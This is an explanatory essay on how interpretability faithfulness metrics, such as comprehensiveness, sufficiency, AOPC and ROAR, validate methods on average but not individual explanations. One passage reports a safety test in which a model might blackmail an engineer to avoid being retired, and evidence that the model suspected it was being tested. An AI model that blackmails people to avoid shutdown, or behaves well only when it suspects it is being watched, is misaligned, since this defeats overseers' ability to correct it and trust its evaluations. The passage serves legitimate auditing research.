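# When an interpretability metric validates a method overall but not individual explanations

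## What an explanation claims and what a score measures

Interpretability research tries to work out what machine-learning models compute and why they give the outputs they do. Its methods produce explanations, which are statements about why a model produced an output or what its internal state contains. Researchers usually validate a method by averaging some measure of quality over a large set of inputs, which gives them one number for the method. But someone who has to act on an explanation normally has a single explanation of one output and needs to know whether it is right.

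US lenders must tell a rejected loan applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the CFPB, a federal regulator. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a case in which the notice has room for two reasons. A model scores default risk in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up. The applicant has a short credit history and uses a large share of the available credit. Together these add 4 points, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. The bank's selection method splits a joint effect evenly between its causes, so credit history and credit use get 2 points each, and the notice names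 late payments and credit checks.

Both factors named in the notice did count against the applicant. But correcting the entry for credit use alone would take off 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that entry is a clerical error, the applicant would find nothing in the notice to suggest checking it. The notice correctly lists the factors with the largest shares in the score, but it is wrong as a guide to which entry is most worth checking.

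Auditors of language models face the same kind of problem. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a Claude model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one run Claude Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning gave no hint that it suspected a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a tool that turns the model's internal state into text, and the text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that sentence is correct, the auditor should give the good behaviour less weight than if the tool made it up, because a model that suspects a test may act differently outside one. The auditor therefore has to judge whether this particular sentence is correct.

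### Four kinds of explanation

The loan notice uses feature attribution. This kind of explanation takes a model, one input and the model's output, and gives a number for each feature of the input (an entry in a loan file, a word, a pixel). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the list of numbers as a way of distributing credit or blame for a single prediction. For images, researchers draw the numbers as a heat map, or saliency map. The numbers are meaningful only relative to a reference input, because they assign credit for the difference between two scores. In the loan example, the contributions of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 add up to 9.5, the whole gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. A different reference applicant would give different contributions. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as a prediction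 of what would happen if someone changed the feature, which most methods do not compute.

As a neural network processes a text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and each position. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a property, such as "this word is a verb" or "the answer is false", often with a probability. Researchers train it on activations from inputs where they already know the property. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace the popularity of probes to a series of studies that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. More recent probes are meant to detect deception. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes that are used on a model instructed to answer truthfully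 or falsely, and that predict the instructed answer from its activations.

A probe reading supports only the claim that information about the property is present in this activation. The model may not use that information. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews experiments in which researchers removed a property that a probe had found in a model's activations, and the model's performance did not necessarily fall by much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should serve only to generate hypotheses about what the model uses.

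In dictionary learning, nobody picks the property in advance. The method uses a large collection of activations to learn a set of directions, called the dictionary, so that adding up a few of them roughly rebuilds any one activation. This is usually done with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to do the rebuilding. Researchers call the dictionary entries "features", confusingly, because the word also means the input variables in feature attribution. For one activation, the output is a short list of active features with their strengths. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied how Claude handled a sum with the answer 491, one of the active features had a label that meant roughly "ends with 91". Such an explanation claims that the feature is active here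 and that the label correctly describes what the feature responds to. The second claim depends on somebody's reading of examples, so it can be wrong even when the feature is active.

Verbal explanations are written in ordinary prose. Some describe an activation, like the one in the blackmail test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce these with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilds and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though the researchers find that the descriptions become more informative during training. Verbal explanations also include the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, where the implied claim is that the written steps led to the answer.

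A verbal explanation can easily contain a dozen statements, some true and some false. A "claim" here is the smallest part of an explanation that can be true or false by itself. The loan notice contains two claims, one for each reason.

### Faithfulness, and why nobody has the answer key

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model does, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model.

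They also use a thought experiment to show how the two get confused. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions. The system would score well in a study of user performance, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model relied on.

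Most explanations cannot be checked against ground truth, meaning known right answers, because there is none. A bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, so it can check its model's predictions, but it has no record of why the model scored an applicant as it did, apart from the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judgement cannot replace ground truth, because people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them. There is also no ground truth for the suspicion in the blackmail test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. For this reason, a 2026 forum post on the same tool, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, uses the word "plausible" instead of "true".

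Researchers can sometimes create test data for which they know the correct explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried generating images by fixed rules, so that they would know which pixels ought to matter. They could only do this with very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex ones. Some claims can also be checked against the prompt, though a claim about what the model suspected cannot. For example, the text-writing tool once produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as if it had appeared in the prompt, and anyone who reads the prompt can see that it had not.

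When ground truth is missing, researchers mainly use interventions instead. They change the input or the internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In the loan case, one could reset credit use to the reference applicant's value and run the model again. The score would fall by 4 points, although the attribution for credit use was 2. This doesn't contradict the attribution, which only divides up a total, but it shows that the 2 shouldn't be read as the effect of resetting credit use.

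An intervention can test an explanation only once it is clear what the explanation claims, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that explanations of this sort leave that open. Naming two factors might mean that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness, a common test of the first reading, removes the named factors and measures how far the score falls. Sufficiency, a common test of the second, keeps only the named factors and measures how much of the score remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This happens in the loan file, where the bank's notice names late payments and credit checks, and a rival notice names credit use and late payments. Resetting the bank's two factors lowers the score by 5.5, and resetting the rival's two lowers it by 7, so the rival does better on comprehensiveness.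 Keeping only the bank's two factors leaves 5.5 points, against 3 for the rival, so the bank's notice does better on sufficiency.

In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Tomsett and colleagues note the standard rule that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. Their experiments include a plain edge detector, which draws outlines that look a lot like saliency maps. It always gives the same map for the same image but ignores the network, so it is perfectly reliable and worthless as an explanation of that network.

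Agreement between models is another form of consistency that people could mistake for correctness. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes a score for a single input, based on how closely attributions agree across several models that make equivalent predictions. A further model agreed with the others 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The score is therefore useful to check before presenting an explanation as stable. A high score is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful to the particular model the bank runs, because two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, and their correct explanations would then differ.

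### Validating a method and validating an explanation

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the fidelity of an explanation method from the fidelity of an individual explanation ("fidelity" is their word for faithfulness). They observe that the metrics in use assess the method, while people often care about the individual explanation, especially if they mean to base a decision on one output. We call the first quantity the dataset-level score and the second per-item validity, which is whether a particular explanation of a particular input is correct.

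A metric's reported score may not show how well a method explains any single image. One popular metric deletes an image's pixels in order of their supposed importance, records how fast the classifier's confidence falls, and averages the results over all images. Each image gets a score, but only the mean is reported. Another metric deletes the supposedly important pixels throughout the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy, so it never produces a score for a single image.

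Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, write the relation down formally. Take a classifier f that assigns landscape photographs to habitats, and suppose it labels a photograph x "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Two photographs with the same explanation ought to get the same label. The local consistency at x is therefore

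m(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)],

where x′ is a random photograph from among those that receive the same explanation as x. The global consistency is the average of m(x) over all photographs. Now suppose that 95% of the photographs with the zebra explanation get the label "savannah" and the other 5% get "rainforest". Each savannah photograph scores 0.95 and each rainforest photograph 0.05, and the average for the group is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Somebody holding one of the rainforest photographs would learn very little from the 0.905.

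Both quantities also depend on which photographs the model is given. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. The score changes with the continent even though the model and its explanations stay the same. Even the local score is based on other photographs with the same explanation, so it does not directly check the explanation of the photograph at hand.

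Testing for faithfulness is fairly common in research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods. In that survey, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The survey is small, but it suggests the same gap that Tomsett and colleagues described.

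Dataset-level scores are still useful for choosing a method. A bank that will send out thousands of notices has to pick one method for all of them, and an average over many applicants is the right sort of evidence for that decision. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares methods in this way, ranking four of them in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, with 200 held-out points for the evaluation. The choice of metric still matters, because the paper's ranking agreed only moderately with the one from an established metric called faithfulness correlation, with an average rank correlation of 0.452.

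A dataset-level score can also supply a starting estimate for a new case. If a method gave the correct explanation in 90 of 100 tests with known answers, 90% is a sensible first estimate of the probability that its next explanation is correct, provided the new case resembles the tested ones, which statisticians call the reference class. Many scores cannot be used this way because they are not rates of correct explanations. For example, an average correlation of 0.9 between attributions and changes in the output does not mean that 90% of the explanations are correct.

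The auditor with the blackmail transcript has some evidence of this general kind. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's texts showed signs of Claude being aware of a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary user conversations. A difference that large is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but it doesn't show whether the sentence about a constructed scenario is correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the tool on 50 transcripts of internal coding work, where they expected little awareness of tests, and it flagged two. They read those two and found that both were conversations about designing evaluations.

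## How an average can hide wrong explanations

Many dataset-level scores are means of per-item scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A high mean limits how many items can score badly, and this limit is easy to calculate.

### What a mean of 0.9 allows

Suppose that a method's explanations have a mean score of 0.9. Call the distance between an item's score and 1 its shortfall, so that the mean shortfall is 0.1. Let p be the share of items with a shortfall of at least a. These items alone add at least p × a to the mean shortfall, and no other item can take anything away, because a shortfall is never negative. So p × a cannot exceed 0.1, which gives

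p ≤ 0.1 / a.

This follows from Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages. When a = 0.5, at most 20% of the items can score 0.5 or lower, and when a = 1, at most 10% can score 0.

Methods with the same mean score can differ in how often their explanations fail. The mean is 0.9 if 80 explanations in 100 score 1 and the other 20 score 0.5, if 90 score 1 and ten score 0, or if all 100 score 0.9. Someone relying on a single explanation would care a great deal which method produced it, because the second method fails completely one time in ten, while the third is never far off.

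Testing on more inputs doesn't remove the problem. A confidence interval around the mean measures how precisely the mean is known, and it narrows as the test gets larger, however much the individual scores differ. If the method that scores 1 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the rest is tested on 10,000 inputs, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the mean is then 0.3 / √10,000, or 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.894 to 0.906, even though 1,000 of the explanations scored 0. A histogram would show them, and it would require no extra testing because the individual scores were already needed to compute the mean.

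Real scores can be very uneven. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, studied how far four language models depend on the reasoning they write before answering. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and recorded how much the probability of the original answer fell. On English questions that mainly test knowledge, the probability fell noticeably for only 4% of answers, so the English average comes almost entirely from a few answers and describes the rest poorly. In Yoruba the share was 35%, and the average was higher because more answers depended on the written reasoning. Among the answers that depended on it, the size of the drop showed no significant trend with how much text exists in a language.

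### When pooled data reverse the result

For other dataset-level scores, researchers pool the data from all inputs and compute a single number. This number can be high even if every input's explanation is wrong.

Here is an invented example with two questions, each containing two factors that might affect a model's answer. The first column of numbers gives each factor's actual effect. The second gives the effect that the model's explanations imply, measured by how often they cite the factor.

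| Question and factor | Actual effect | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, factor A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Question 1, factor B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Question 2, factor C | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Question 2, factor D | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In both questions the explanations give more weight to the factor that matters less. Within each question, the correlation between the columns is therefore −1, on a scale from −1 for a perfect reversal to 1 for a perfect match in direction. Across all four rows, though, the correlation is 0.96. Each column has a mean of 0.5, the products of the paired deviations from the mean add up to 0.48, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 0.5, which gives 0.48 / 0.5. The pooled correlation is high because both numbers are larger throughout question 2 than in question 1. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses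 inside every group.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare the factors that language models cite with the factors that change their answers. They chose their dataset-level score with this danger in mind, computing a correlation for each question and then taking the mean. In the invented case, the score would correctly be −1.

Their score is still a mean, so it can hide questions with low or even negative correlations. On questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-4o's dataset-level score was 0.56. The mean shortfall from 1 is then 0.44, so by the same inequality up to 44% of the questions could score 0 or lower. Matton and colleagues estimate a score of −0.34 for one question they examine closely, although the uncertainty range includes small positive values.

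Resck and colleagues found Simpson's paradox in real faithfulness measurements. Across eight languages, on knowledge questions, the correlation between the model's average confidence in a language and its average reliance on its written reasoning was −0.97. Within a language, the correlation between the confidence of an answer and its reliance was −0.01. Low confidence therefore helps predict in which languages the models rely more on their reasoning, but not which answers within a language depend on it. Eight languages is a small sample, but the pattern didn't depend on one choice of measure. Across 216 combinations of measure, intervention and question type, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

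### Which cases the average covers

A test set usually looks like ordinary use. The cases on an auditor's desk often don't, because auditors tend to open a file after a complaint, or because an output looked strange. Suppose that a method explains 95% of routine cases correctly but only 40% of unusual ones. On a test set where 5% of the cases are unusual, its rate of correct explanations is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.9225,

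or about 92%. If 80% of the auditor's files are unusual, the rate is

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51.

Both figures are accurate for the cases they describe. But an auditor who relied on the published figure would expect errors in 8% of the files, when 49% contain them.

The mix of cases can even change which method scores highest. Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations with different shares of high earners and measured the consistency of four explanation methods on each. Anchors, which explains an output by a rule that the input satisfies, scored highest in one population, at 0.934. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, scored highest in the other, at 0.885. They advise checking a method on the population it will be used on before putting it into use.

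The explanation for a single unusual file from the auditor's pile seems to have a 92% chance of being correct if we class it with cases in general, 51% if we class it with the auditor's files, and 40% if we class it with unusual cases. This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as a frequency or a degree of belief, so changing the definition doesn't solve the problem.

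Judging an explanation by the narrowest class that fits, here the unusual cases, means relying on few tested cases. If five of the 100 test cases were unusual, the 40% accuracy comes from two correct explanations out of five, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 85%. The narrowest possible class contains only the file in question, for which nobody knows the answer. Testing more unusual cases would narrow this interval. With 40 correct out of 100, it would run from about 30% to 50%.

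Group statistics can tell us something about a single case. If researchers tested the method on cases selected in the same way as the auditor's file, and the auditor knows nothing else that sets this file apart, then the success rate on those cases is a justified probability that this explanation is right. Doctors and insurers often reason this way. But the second condition is hard to meet. An auditor who notices that the file has missing entries, and knows that the method works poorly on such files, has to use the success rate for that narrower class instead. Even when the test cases match the file well, a 95% success rate means that someone who relies on 20 such explanations should expect one of them to be wrong, without knowing which.

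*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. A bank that sends thousands of notices can therefore benefit from these tools, but an applicant who holds one of those notices still faces the problem.

A score computed for each input can help by sorting cases into narrower classes. The agreement score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* does this, although it measures agreement between models, not correctness. The paper calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees and warns that the cut-offs were fitted to its own experiments. A lender using the score would have to remeasure the rates on its own applicants.

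### A benchmark with no score for one image

Averaging over narrower classes requires a score for each item. The metric mentioned earlier that deletes pixels and trains a new model, a widely used benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), doesn't produce scores for individual items. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for saliency maps.

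ROAR starts with a trained image classifier and a method that ranks the pixels of each image by importance. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, using a fixed share of the image's pixels that ranges from 10% to 90% across settings. They then train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. They do this five times for each setting and average the results. The further the accuracy falls, the better the ranking method is supposed to be.

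Hooker and colleagues retrained the classifier on altered images because the original may fail on them simply for being unfamiliar. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier trained on images altered in this way still reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived. With retraining, three popular attribution methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Only averaging the squares of many noisy maps, or taking their variance, clearly beat the random ranking.

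This is useful evidence about methods, but it is almost no evidence about any particular map. If a method gives one test image a completely wrong map, this changes at most whether the new classifier gets that image right, which moves the accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 test images by 0.002 percentage points. By comparison, accuracy under random deletion reportedly varied by 0.13 points between training runs.

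Looking up the new classifier's result for that one image wouldn't help much either. That classifier learned from more than a million images, each altered according to its own map, and it isn't the one whose output needed explaining. Retraining can also make a correct map look wrong. If an image carries the same information in two places and the original classifier used one of them, the new classifier can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays high after the deletion. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing several levels of deletion. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their experiments on scores for individual maps, partly because it requires so much computation and partly because it could not supply such scores.

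ROAR may be unreliable even as a test of methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before running the benchmark. The blurring uses no information about the classifier, so it cannot add any to the map, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The likely reason is the shape of the deleted area. Blurred maps mark solid patches, and deleting a patch removes more information from a picture than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained classifier was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was deleted and 28% accurate after a random rectangle of the same size was deleted, although neither deletion depended on any classifier.

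Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better while losing all its information about the model. In their example, each image has two pixels, and the correct label always equals the first. The original maps mark either the first or the second pixel, depending on the model. Processing then makes every map mark the first pixel, whatever the model. Deleting that pixel removes everything that could reveal the label, so retrained accuracy falls to chance, which is the best possible score. The processed map would be the same even for a model that ignored the first pixel.

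### What it takes to score one explanation

The consistency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, has a value for every input. They pair it with a second measure, sufficiency. (The sufficiency test in the loan example, which keeps only the named factors, is a different thing with the same name.) Consistency compares a photograph with the others that received the same explanation. Sufficiency compares it with all the photographs that the explanation is true of. A picture might contain a zebra and still get the explanation "contains a baobab tree". It would then count towards the sufficiency of "contains a zebra", but not towards its consistency. For an input x, the local sufficiency is

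s(x) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)],

where x′ is a random input that fits the explanation of x. The global sufficiency is the average of s(x) over all inputs.

One example is the census record of a 38-year-old man in farming or fishing. A model predicts that he earns no more than $50,000, and the Anchors method can explain this prediction with a looser or a stricter rule, depending on a setting. Anchors used the looser rule to explain 2,364 test records, all with the same prediction, so the rule's consistency is 1. The rule is true of 7,438 records, and 7,049 of these have the same prediction, so its sufficiency is 0.95. The stricter rule also has a consistency of 1, based on 53 records, and its sufficiency is 0.98.

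These scores evaluate a single explanation, which ROAR could not do, but they need a baseline. An empty rule, which fits every record, has a sufficiency equal to the share of all records with that prediction, so 0.95 is impressive only if that share is much lower. The scores also do not show that the model used the features in the rule, because features correlated with the real cause can predict the output equally well.

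Estimating local consistency requires a sample of inputs with the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the sample has to grow in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result they use, gives a sample size of about 600 for an error of at most 0.05 with 90% probability. Finding that many inputs can be hard. Anchors gave the stricter rule to roughly one test record in 300, so collecting 600 with that rule would take about 180,000 records, but the entire dataset has 48,842.

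For the global scores, the number of different explanations matters most. The estimator compares each sampled input with the other sampled inputs that share its explanation (or, for sufficiency, fit it), and counts 0 if there are none. If a method can give K different explanations, a sample of

n ≥ K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

keeps the mean squared error at or below ε. With 2,048 explanations and ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, this comes to some 14 million inputs. The formula is a worst case, and practice can be much kinder. In one experiment the model was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the path through the tree served as the explanation. The true score was therefore exactly 1. For a tree with 2,048 endpoints, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 samples.

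If every explanation is unique, no finite sample is large enough to estimate a method's consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by comparing two explanation methods on an infinite set of inputs. The first gives each input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second pairs inputs that have opposite outputs and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely not contain both members of any pair, so the two methods will look identical in it.

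SHAP's exact numbers determine the model's output, so its true consistency is 1. On the census records the estimate was only 0.02, because nearly every explanation was unique. Grouping similar explanations addresses this problem, but the score then depends on how they are grouped. Rounding the numbers to one decimal place raised the census estimate to 0.95, while the same rounding left the estimate at 0 on a dataset of chess positions. Verbal explanations are harder to group, because two descriptions of an activation rarely match word for word, and someone would first have to decide which texts count as the same explanation.

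## Scoring a single feature attribution

Dasgupta and colleagues' consistency measure requires many other inputs with the same explanation, which can be hard to find. Most criteria for scoring one attribution don't require this search. Instead, the evaluator creates comparison inputs by altering the original input, then runs the model on each altered version.

An invented model makes it easier to compare these criteria. It rates how positive a film review is by looking for three words. A review earns 0.6 points if it contains "wonderful" or "superb" (or both), and 0.4 points if it contains "recommend". Let a, b and c stand for the three words, with the value 1 if the word is there and 0 if not. The score is

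s = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4 × c.

A review with all three words scores 1.

### Five criteria

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two tests from the loan example, apply to an explanation that names a set of features R. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score without those features:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

A high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain:

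sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

This formula gives the part of the score that is lost, whereas the loan example gave the part that remained, so a low value is good here. Before applying either test to an attribution, the evaluator has to turn it into a set of features, usually the few with the highest numbers.

The size of these falls depends on how far the score can fall. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) therefore divides comprehensiveness by the fall from blanking out the whole text. If blanking out everything lowers the score by 0.25, a fall of 0.2 is 80% of what was possible.

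The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the metric described earlier that deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance. It works for any kind of feature, and the evaluator stops after L deletions. AOPC is the average fall over these steps, including the starting point, where nothing has gone yet:

AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], for k = 0 to L.

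Suppose an attribution for the film review ranks "recommend" first, "wonderful" second and "superb" third. The falls are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, which average 0.45. If the order is "wonderful", "superb", "recommend", the falls are 0, 0, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.4, so the first order does better. Evaluators also run the test backwards, removing the least important features first, and then a low value is good.

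The other two criteria use the numbers in the attribution as well as their order. Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, treats the attribution as a prediction. The evaluator draws a random change I and subtracts it from the input. According to the attribution φ, the score should fall by φ·I, which is each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature, summed over all features. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

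infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

An infidelity of zero is perfect, but the result depends on which changes the evaluator draws, and the definition leaves that choice open. For the film review, one attribution splits the shared 0.6 points evenly, giving 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Another lists what happens when each word is removed alone, giving 0, 0 and 0.4. If the evaluator always removes one word at random, the split attribution has an infidelity of (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06, and the other has 0. If the evaluator always removes all three words together, the model's score falls by 1, exactly as the split attribution predicts, so its infidelity is 0. The other attribution predicts a fall of 0.4, so its infidelity is 0.36 and the ranking reverses.

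Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a correlation measure in 2018. The evaluator removes each feature alone, records the fall in the score, and computes the Pearson correlation between these falls and the attributions:

F = corr(φᵢ, s(x) − s(x without feature i)), taken over all features i.

The result lies between −1 and 1. The measure ignores scale, so both attributions of the film review get a perfect 1, although only one of them gives "wonderful" any credit. The measure is still used, for example in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks three explanation methods on 32 datasets.

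None of the five criteria has a pass mark, so an auditor cannot tell from the formula whether a comprehensiveness score of 0.4 is good enough.

### Opposite rankings without any error

Suppose one explanation of the film review names only "wonderful" and another names only "recommend". Keeping only "wonderful" reduces the score from 1 to 0.6, so its sufficiency is 0.4. Keeping only "recommend" reduces it to 0.4, so its sufficiency is 0.6. Lower sufficiency is better, so "wonderful" is the better explanation by that metric. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the word is removed, and higher is better. Removing "wonderful" leaves the score at 1, because "superb" provides the same 0.6 points, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Removing "recommend" lowers the score by 0.4, so "recommend" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

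Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. One such case is enough, so rank-non-equivalent criteria may disagree often or rarely in practice.

No two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent. The proof uses a single model with four features and three attributions of the same output, and each criterion ranks a different attribution first. The attribution that infidelity ranks first exactly matches the effect of removing each feature alone, but it comes last on both of the other criteria. The model isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

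Shanklin and colleagues break a criterion into three parts to locate such differences. The comparisons are the altered inputs the evaluator runs the model on. The assessment determines what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number. The table applies this scheme to the five criteria.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
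|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after a random change | Squared gap between predicted and actual fall (small is good) | Mean |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | Fall in the score (small is good) | None, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | Fall in the score (large is good) | None, as there is one comparison |
| AOPC | The input without its top 0, 1, 2, … L features | Fall in the score (large is good) | Mean |
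| Correlation measure | The input without each feature in turn | Actual fall, paired with the attribution | Pearson correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment and differ only in what the evaluator removes. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight criteria into this scheme of removal and assessment. The correlation measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola isn't one of the eight, but it is the simplest case of a listed criterion in which the evaluator removes random groups of features. ROAR doesn't fit because it retrains the model.

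### Ten thousand images and one edge detector

A proof that criteria can disagree does not show how much they disagree on real saliency maps. Tomsett and colleagues measured this on one convolutional network, which they trained to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The network classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

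Four methods produced saliency maps for all the test images. Sensitivity analysis measures how steeply the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and gradient-times-input multiplies this slope by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance back through the network from the output to the pixels. The fourth method was a version of SHAP. The edge detector described earlier, which ignores the network, served as a baseline.

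Tomsett and colleagues scored the maps with the correlation measure and with AOPC, removing up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels. They ran AOPC starting from the most relevant pixels and also starting from the least relevant. They removed a pixel by replacing it with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

For each metric, they then ranked the methods separately on every image and asked how well the rankings agreed. They borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, where several raters score the same tests, and treated each image as a rater. Krippendorff's alpha is

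α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the ranking was the same on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agreed no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest alpha in the experiment was 0.48, for AOPC with 100 pixels removed, most relevant first, and replaced with the average colour. It was this high partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low on that test. With only the four real methods, alpha was 0.37. For the correlation measure with the same replacement, alpha was 0.18 with the edge detector and 0.04 without it.

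A low alpha means a ranking of methods on some images poorly predicts the ranking on the next. It doesn't prove the scores are wrong. If SHAP explained frogs best and deep Taylor decomposition explained trucks best, a perfect metric would rank them differently on different images and also get a low alpha.

Changing the replacement colour tests the score for a single map more directly. The image, the map and the order of removal all stay the same, so the score should ideally stay nearly the same too. Across images, the correlation between the AOPC scores with the two replacements ranged from 0.57 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Those correlations are fairly strong, but a map could easily score well with one colour and only moderately with the other. The method with the best average score also changed, from gradient-times-input with the average colour to SHAP with random colours.

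The direction of removal mattered even more: removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient-times-input came last. An auditor who relied on this version of AOPC would have preferred maps that contain no information about the network.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting these with the average colour removes little information that the classifier uses. Second, SHAP and gradient-times-input give negative relevance to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the backwards test removes those pixels first. The classifier's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of images, so removing evidence against its prediction could hardly raise the score. On the 1,600 images where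 its confidence was 0.8 or lower, both methods beat random removal.

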